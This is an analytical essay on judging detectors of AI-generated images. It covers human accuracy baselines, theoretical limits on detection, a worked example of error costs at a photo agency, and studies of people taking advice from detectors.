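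Agreement between people and these models is also weaker evidence than it seems. Vision-language models learn largely from pictures that people chose and descriptions that people wrote, so they may have learned to miss the same things people miss. In the test by Tan and colleagues, people's errors on individual images were only weakly related to the models' errors, so the agreement is also limited.

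People's balanced accuracy on the edited images was about 64%, but B-Free, an existing detector, reached 81%. The best possible detector must therefore score at least about 81%, which makes the edits a poor example of images that even the best detector would score low on.

Gushchin and colleagues found similar gaps when they trained existing detectors on images from their own collection. On their hardest processed images, the best specialized detector had a ranking score (AUC) of 55.0% before this training, and the best trained one reached 75.2%. On the unprocessed versions, the detector DIRE went from 47.9%, slightly worse than guessing, to 86.9%. The test images were the same before and after, so the earlier scores reflected the detectors' training and were far below what the best possible detector could achieve.

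Their method of choosing hard images also tests the third premise, that visible and invisible differences shrink together. They described each image by its subject, objects and visual quality, then kept only the kinds of image that were about equally common among real and AI images. This lowered the average AUC of existing detectors by only 1.7 percentage points, from 82.6% to 80.9%. Using only the hardest generators lowered it to 72.3%, and then keeping only images that a vision-language model had rated high-quality lowered it to 71.6%.

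Matching the visible content and choosing better-looking images therefore made little difference to the detectors. The choice of generator mattered more, although part of that drop may reflect how the researchers decided which generators were hardest. A model's quality rating is also only a rough substitute for human judgment. Still, the results suggest that a very convincing image can be almost as easy for software to detect as a less convincing one.

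How hard people find a generator's images to detect can help researchers decide which generators to test first. But it is too loosely related to what software can find to serve as an estimate of the best possible detector's accuracy.

### Theoretical limits and their assumptions

Several researchers have tried to derive limits on detection without using human scores at all. Sadasivan and colleagues proved that no detector can have an AUC above

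1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The theorem comes from work on text, but it holds for any two collections, including images. If the total variation distance (TV) between them is 20%, a detector's AUC can't exceed 68%. An AUC of 90% requires a TV of at least 55%, and catching 90% of AI items with a 1% false alarm rate requires a TV of at least 89%.

Calculating a limit from the theorem requires a value for TV. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that TV falls as AI models improve, but acknowledge that its true value is extremely hard to estimate. They support the assumption with two experiments. In the first, small neural networks learned an artificial language of three-word sequences for which the researchers could calculate TV exactly, and larger networks came closer to the original. In the second, they compared ordinary web text with text from four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model. To make the calculation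 manageable, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and looked only at the order of the groups. TV was again lower for larger models.

But sorting words into five groups hides differences between words in the same group, just as the viewer in the noise example merged two levels. The full TV could be much higher than these estimates, and it might not fall at the same rate. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) nevertheless concludes that detection is a "transient phenomenon" that will work only until AI text comes close enough to human writing.

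*Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) has a similar gap in its argument about deepfakes. It infers that diffusion models have a smaller total variation distance (TV) from real material than GANs do, and so a lower ceiling on detection, because they score better on the Fréchet inception distance (FID). But FID compares only the average and spread of certain features that a neural network extracts from each collection. Two collections can match on both and still differ in the fine detail that a detector uses. Gushchin and colleagues give a similar warning about a distance of this kind that they used to check their own images.

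*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) accepts the theorem but argues that detection can still work when TV is small, because an investigator often has many items from one source, such as all the posts from a social media account. A TV of 10% for a single item limits the AUC to about 60%, but the TV for a set of independent items approaches 100% as the set grows. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) discusses the same bounds for images and also rejects the claim that detection is impossible.

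In the noise example, the best possible accuracy is 70% with one image, 75% with two from the same source, and 80.5% with three. The number of images needed grows with 1/TV², so halving TV roughly quadruples it. Combining images doesn't raise the ceiling for a single image, and it helps less if the images resemble one another, as pictures from one prompt do, or if the account mixes photographs with AI images.

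The same mathematics can apply within one image. *Limits of Deepfake Detection* (2019) treats a GAN image as many independent pixels, which makes the chance of error fall exponentially with the number of pixels. By its formulas, a TV of just 1% per pixel would make errors practically impossible in an image of a million pixels. The paper assumes independence only to simplify the problem. Neighboring pixels in real images are closely related, so the true error would be much larger. But the calculation shows how differences too small for anyone to see could add up to strong evidence, which is the main reason to doubt the second premise of the limit argument.

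In *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) derived a limit for detectors that must also be robust, meaning that their classifications rarely change when someone adds random noise to the features they extract from an image. The more noise a detector has to tolerate, the lower its highest possible AUC, especially if real and fake images have similar features. In their experiments on faked faces, detectors that tolerated more noise scored lower. The limit doesn't apply to a detector that works only on undamaged files, because it doesn't have to be robust in this way.

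### What would lower the ceiling

The best possible detector's accuracy falls as generated images come to match the statistics of photographs. In *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025) prove that if a generator produces every possible image exactly as often as it occurs among real ones, no detector can do better than always guessing "real" or "generated", whichever is more common. That gives 50% accuracy on an even mix. Calling the race "unwinnable" assumes that generators can keep approaching that point.

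The researchers trained a separate diffusion model on each of 19 collections of 32-by-32-pixel images, then trained six detectors on the output. The detectors had the most trouble with the simplest collections, which the generators copied almost perfectly. On the most varied collections, small detectors did badly but larger ones stayed accurate, so the small detectors scored well below what the best possible detector could achieve.

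In a further test on medical scans, detection became easier at higher resolution, and every detector was very accurate at 128 by 128 pixels. Ordinary photographs are much larger, but current generators are also much better than the small ones in this experiment.

Compression, blurring and shrinking can also lower the best possible detector's score. If real and AI images go through the same processing, TV can fall but not rise, because processing can't add evidence of where an image came from. After training, DIRE had an AUC of 97.3% on one set of clean test images from Gushchin and colleagues but only 77.9% on processed copies. The best possible detector's score may have fallen by less, since the researchers deliberately left some of these types of processing out of training.

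Small edits leave less to detect. If the rest of the photograph is an exact copy of the original, all the evidence must come from the edited area and how it fits its surroundings. Nebioglu and colleagues derive an upper bound on accuracy, which is lower when an edit leaves no processing trace in its surroundings. The bound depends on another measure of statistical difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and reaches 100% when that divergence is 2. Calculating a useful bound would require a reliable estimate of the divergence for real photographs.

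If we know how the images were made, we can sometimes calculate a limit on detector accuracy directly. Suppose an editing tool fails on 30% of photographs and returns them unchanged, but the experimenter still labels them "edited". No detector can tell these from other unedited photographs of the same kind. TV is then at most 70%, so the ceiling is at most 85%.

Without such knowledge, the best evidence for a low ceiling would be a plateau in detectors' scores. Researchers would train several kinds of detectors on images from the same generator and with the same processing as the test images, and keep adding images and enlarging the detectors. If all of them stopped improving at about the same score, a low ceiling would become plausible. To check that the training can find weak evidence, the researchers could add a faint known signal to some of the AI images and see whether the detectors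 learn to use it.

Nebioglu and colleagues found that detectors' accuracy on edits that leave no trace was still rising by 7.5 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training images. They conclude that better results will require new detector designs, not just more data. They may be right, but that would be a limit of current detectors, not of the images.

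## Setting the standard a detector should meet

The best possible detector may be far more accurate than people, but a newsroom or an insurer has to choose among the detectors available now. Under the yardstick claim's simple rule, a detector is good enough if it does better than people.

### What the comparison is good for

When people already check images, comparing their accuracy with a detector's shows what switching to the detector would change. Suppose an online shop has staff check customers' photographs of damaged goods. Tan and colleagues cite reports of customers who claimed refunds with AI-altered pictures of rotten or broken products, and of platforms that couldn't tell whether AI was involved. On pictures of this general kind, people in their test had a balanced accuracy of about 65%, and the best model about 79%. If the shop rejected the model for making too many mistakes, it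 would be relying on people who make more mistakes than the model does.

The human score also helps in judging a detector's score. A score of 79% is well above what people managed on the legal evidence, but it would be a poor result on Kim and Kim's portraits, where people averaged 85%.

### Why "better than people" isn't a fixed standard

A detector can easily outperform people who are nearly guessing. One that was right about 60% of Pavão's portraits would beat the participants, who scored 54%, but would still be wrong about two in five.

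The human score also depends heavily on how researchers run the test. Kang and colleagues compared 20 models with people on general questions about images. Thirteen models beat people who saw each picture for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, but only six beat people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. The models and questions were the same, so seven models lost their advantage because of the testing conditions, which few papers report.

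Published scores can differ even more. For V\*, a test of small details in large pictures, the published human accuracy is 99%, but Kang and colleagues' participants reached only 61% under the best of four viewing conditions. A model that scored 80% would be about 19 points behind people by one figure and 19 points ahead by the other. (The comparison is rough, because Kang and colleagues used a sample of the questions and only two answer options.)

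Real-or-AI tests have the same problem. A detector with 65% balanced accuracy would have beaten the participants in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* on their first attempt (about 60%) but not on their second (69%). The date of a test also matters. Kim and Kim call their results a "time-stamped snapshot" because they apply to generators available in July 2025.

"Better than people" therefore means little until we know which people, which images and what conditions. Those depend on what the detector is for.

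### Three standards

If images will be checked with or without a detector, the detector only has to do better than the people who check them now. The right test compares it with those staff, working on the pictures they normally receive with their usual time and tools. An average from the general public can be misleading because accuracy varies so much with age and experience.

A detector that will replace or overrule specialists should be better than the best trained examiner. In Ha and colleagues' test on art, a detector with 75% accuracy would have beaten the paid online workers but not the 13 artists with experience of spotting AI images. Claims that a detector is "superhuman" should also rest on this comparison. A detector that is less accurate than these experts can still be useful, because a small group of experts can't check every picture uploaded to a website.

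For some decisions, a detector must meet a standard that doesn't depend on how well people score. A court that relies on a fake photograph does the same harm whether a person or a program authenticated it. Tan and colleagues found that all four vision-language models they tested had higher balanced accuracy than people, but they judged neither people nor models reliable enough for legal use. If both fall short, the court needs other evidence, such as a record of where the picture came from. Such a standard also suits jobs that nobody does now, such as scanning every upload to a large website, because there are no human scores to compare with.

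To decide how good a detector must be, an organization needs to know how common AI images are among the pictures it receives and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### An example with 1,000 images

Suppose a photo agency receives 1,000 portraits, of which 50 are AI-generated. The table applies the hit and false-alarm rates from the portrait test by Kim and colleagues: 84.7% and 14.3% for people, 100% and 22.7% for claude-fable-5, and 87.1% and 1.5% for gpt-5.6-sol.

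| Judge | AI images caught | AI images missed | Real photographs flagged | Total flagged | Share of flagged images that are AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42 | 8 | 136 | 178 | 24% |
| claude-fable-5 | 50 | 0 | 216 | 266 | 19% |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 44 | 6 | 14 | 58 | 75% |

People averaged 85% on the test, but when they call a portrait AI-generated, they are wrong about three times out of four. This is because real photographs outnumber AI images by 19 to 1, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct detections. If half of the portraits were AI-generated, 86% of the ones people flagged would be AI.

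Which judge is best depends on how much worse it is to miss an AI image than to flag a real photograph. The next table shows each judge's total harm, counting one false alarm as 1. The last column shows the harm if the agency accepts every portrait as real without checking.

| Harm of one missed AI image | People | claude-fable-5 | gpt-5.6-sol | No checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 216 | 21 | 50 |
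| 20 | 289 | 216 | 143 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 518 | 216 | 337 | 2,500 |

Gpt-5.6-sol does better than people in every row because it has fewer misses and fewer false alarms. Claude-fable-5 does worse than people if the two mistakes are equally harmful, but better once a miss is more than about 10 times as harmful as a false alarm. Above about 31 times, it also does better than gpt-5.6-sol. A miss might be that much more harmful if it means publishing a fake portrait of a politician, while a false alarm only means a phone call to the photographer. If a flag leads straight to a public accusation, false alarms could easily be more harmful than misses.

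If a miss is less than about three times as harmful as a false alarm, having people check images does more harm than not checking them at all. A detector can therefore do better than people and still not be worth using.

Balanced accuracy suits comparisons on a test, but it includes an implicit assumption about how harmful each kind of error is. It gives this agency's 50 AI images the same total weight as its 950 real ones, so one miss counts as 19 times as harmful as one false alarm. An agency that weighs these errors differently should calculate its own totals.

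The exact figures are uncertain because gpt-5.6-sol's false-alarm rate of 1.5% comes from a single mistake on 66 real photographs. With two mistakes, the rate would have been 3%, and only 60% of the flagged images would be AI. The 95% interval extends to about 8%, and a rate that high would lower the share to 36%. Evaluating a detector for use where AI images are rare requires many more real photographs than this.

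People's rates might also change, because people tend to miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare. A model's results would change if its user moved the cut-off.

### People working with a detector's advice

In many workplaces, a detector only advises the person who makes the decision. Their separate scores don't show how accurate they are together, so researchers have to test the combination.

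*The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large experiment in which participants judged 18 faces alone and then 18 more with help from a detector. Two thirds of the faces came from GANs. People scored about 56% alone and 59% to 61% when they saw the detector's verdict. The detectors were right only 50% to 60% of the time, so their advice couldn't help much.

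The researchers then made up advice that was right 90% of the time. People who received it scored 63%, or 65% if they were told how accurate it was, though with about 50 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. They would have scored 90% if they had always copied the advice. People given advice that was wrong 90% of the time still scored 57%, so participants seem to have largely ignored both kinds of advice.

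Some participants saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the detector, with or without its verdict, but the maps didn't raise their accuracy. This may be because detectors and people rely on different parts of an image, since *AI-Generated Images* found only a partial match between such maps and the places that people find suspicious. But Boyd and colleagues also tried maps from detectors trained to focus on the areas people mark, and those didn't help either.

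Newer experiments show more reliance on advice, and more harm when the advice is wrong. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had 131 people judge images alone and then, at least a day later, judge them again with advice that supposedly came from an AI. Some participants sorted real and AI-generated pictures and others sorted geometric shapes, but the published results combine the two tasks.

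| | Alone | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 66% | 79% |
| Images with correct advice | 66% | 86% |
| Images with wrong advice | 67% | 55% |

(The percentages are calculations from the published counts.)

When the advice was wrong, people scored 12 points lower than they did without advice, and their d' fell from 0.95 to 0.28. They still gained overall because the advice was right about 80% of the time, but people who used it did no better than the advice would have done by itself.

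Peters and Scharlau also told some participants to stay skeptical and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The instruction barely protected them from wrong advice and made them benefit slightly less from correct advice. A warning label on a detector may therefore do little good.

In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, 295 people judged 80 real and GAN-generated faces with advice that was wrong half the time. Those who thought the advice came from an AI correctly judged 76% of faces when the advice was correct and 55% when it was wrong. People who thought the advice came from other humans followed it about as often.

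Overall accuracy was 66%, which the researchers compare with 67% for people without advice in an earlier study. That suggests the effects of correct and wrong advice canceled out. But the researchers had selected faces that people in the earlier study judged fairly well, with average scores of about 72%, so the advice may have done net harm. Some drop was likely even without advice, because people tend to score lower the next time on faces selected for high scores.

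If people responded in the same way to advice that was right 90% of the time, they would score about 74%. They would probably come to trust that advice more, but they would have to trust it a lot more to reach 90% themselves.

Results are similar for the related task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* describes an earlier experiment in which people were more accurate when the software was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, people with AI advice did no better than the AI alone, and telling them how accurate the AI was did not help.

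Alternatively, a person and an AI can judge each case separately, with no advice from the AI, and a second person decides only if they disagree. This gives the same result as a majority vote among the two people and the AI, with less work for the second person. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared this method with ordinary AI advice on ten collections of decisions, including medical diagnoses and deepfake videos but no real-or-AI test with still images. In their simulations, which used people's recorded answers, the method was more accurate than AI advice on all ten, by 4.5 percentage points on average.

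The main reason was that people tended to stick to their first answer. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time, while an independent second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time. The method did worse than advice when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right in 77% of cases.

It also did worse in three comparisons where the AI explained its advice and people alone were right only 51% of the time. People that inaccurate are close to guessing, so a second person's opinion can't settle a disagreement. The human score is therefore useful for deciding how to combine people with a detector, even where it's a poor standard for the detector itself.

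In the photo agency example, combining gpt-5.6-sol with two people in this way would catch about 47 of the 50 AI images and flag about 23 real photographs, if their errors were independent. The model alone would catch 44 and flag 14. The combination would do less harm than the model alone if a miss is more than about 2.4 times as harmful as a false alarm, but one person would have to look at all 1,000 portraits and a second at about 158.

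Advice could also work better if the detector showed how confident it was, but only if it was right more often when its confidence was higher. Tan and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it rated its confidence 5 out of 7, but only 29% of the time when it chose 7. Newer models may rate their confidence more accurately. On the portraits, gpt-5.6-sol's average confidence almost equaled its accuracy, and its confidence was 8.5 points higher when it was right than when it was wrong.

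None of these still-image experiments gave people advice from a 2026 model about pictures from 2026 generators, and the 2025 and 2026 experiments used invented advice. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), a study of fake video with sound, calls for controlled experiments on whether detectors' verdicts and explanations help people. It recommends measuring whether people rely on the advice at the right times, which answer they lean toward, how well their confidence matches their accuracy, and how well they perform on new material.

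### What a human baseline should report

Published guidance on human baselines comes mostly from other areas of AI testing, but it applies well here. *STREAM (ChemBio)* covers the participants and the conditions of the test, and Kang and colleagues add details about how people see the images. Besides describing the images and how the researchers chose them, a usable baseline for image detection should state:

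- how many people took part, how the researchers recruited them, and any relevant training or experience
- how many people dropped out or were excluded, and why
- how many people judged each image
- the exact question and answer options, and what people knew about the share of AI images
- any examples, feedback or outside tools
- the viewing time, the size of the images on the screen, and whether people could zoom in
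- the hit rate and false-alarm rate, with the spread between people and a margin of error
- every difference between the human test and the detector's test, including differences in scoring
- the dates of the test

Papers often omit basic details about their human tests. Kang and colleagues examined 49 papers with a human baseline, and 28 didn't say how many people took part. Only one gave a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues note that the tests may have been careful, but readers can't tell. They recommend describing a score as limited by the display if people couldn't zoom in to see small details.

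AI companies' reports also have gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three spring 2025 reports with the STREAM standard. The companies included many of the recommended details inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports.

Tan and colleagues report that 205 people started their test and 136 finished it. If the people who dropped out were mostly those who found the task hard, the published score of 64.8% is higher than the whole group would have achieved.
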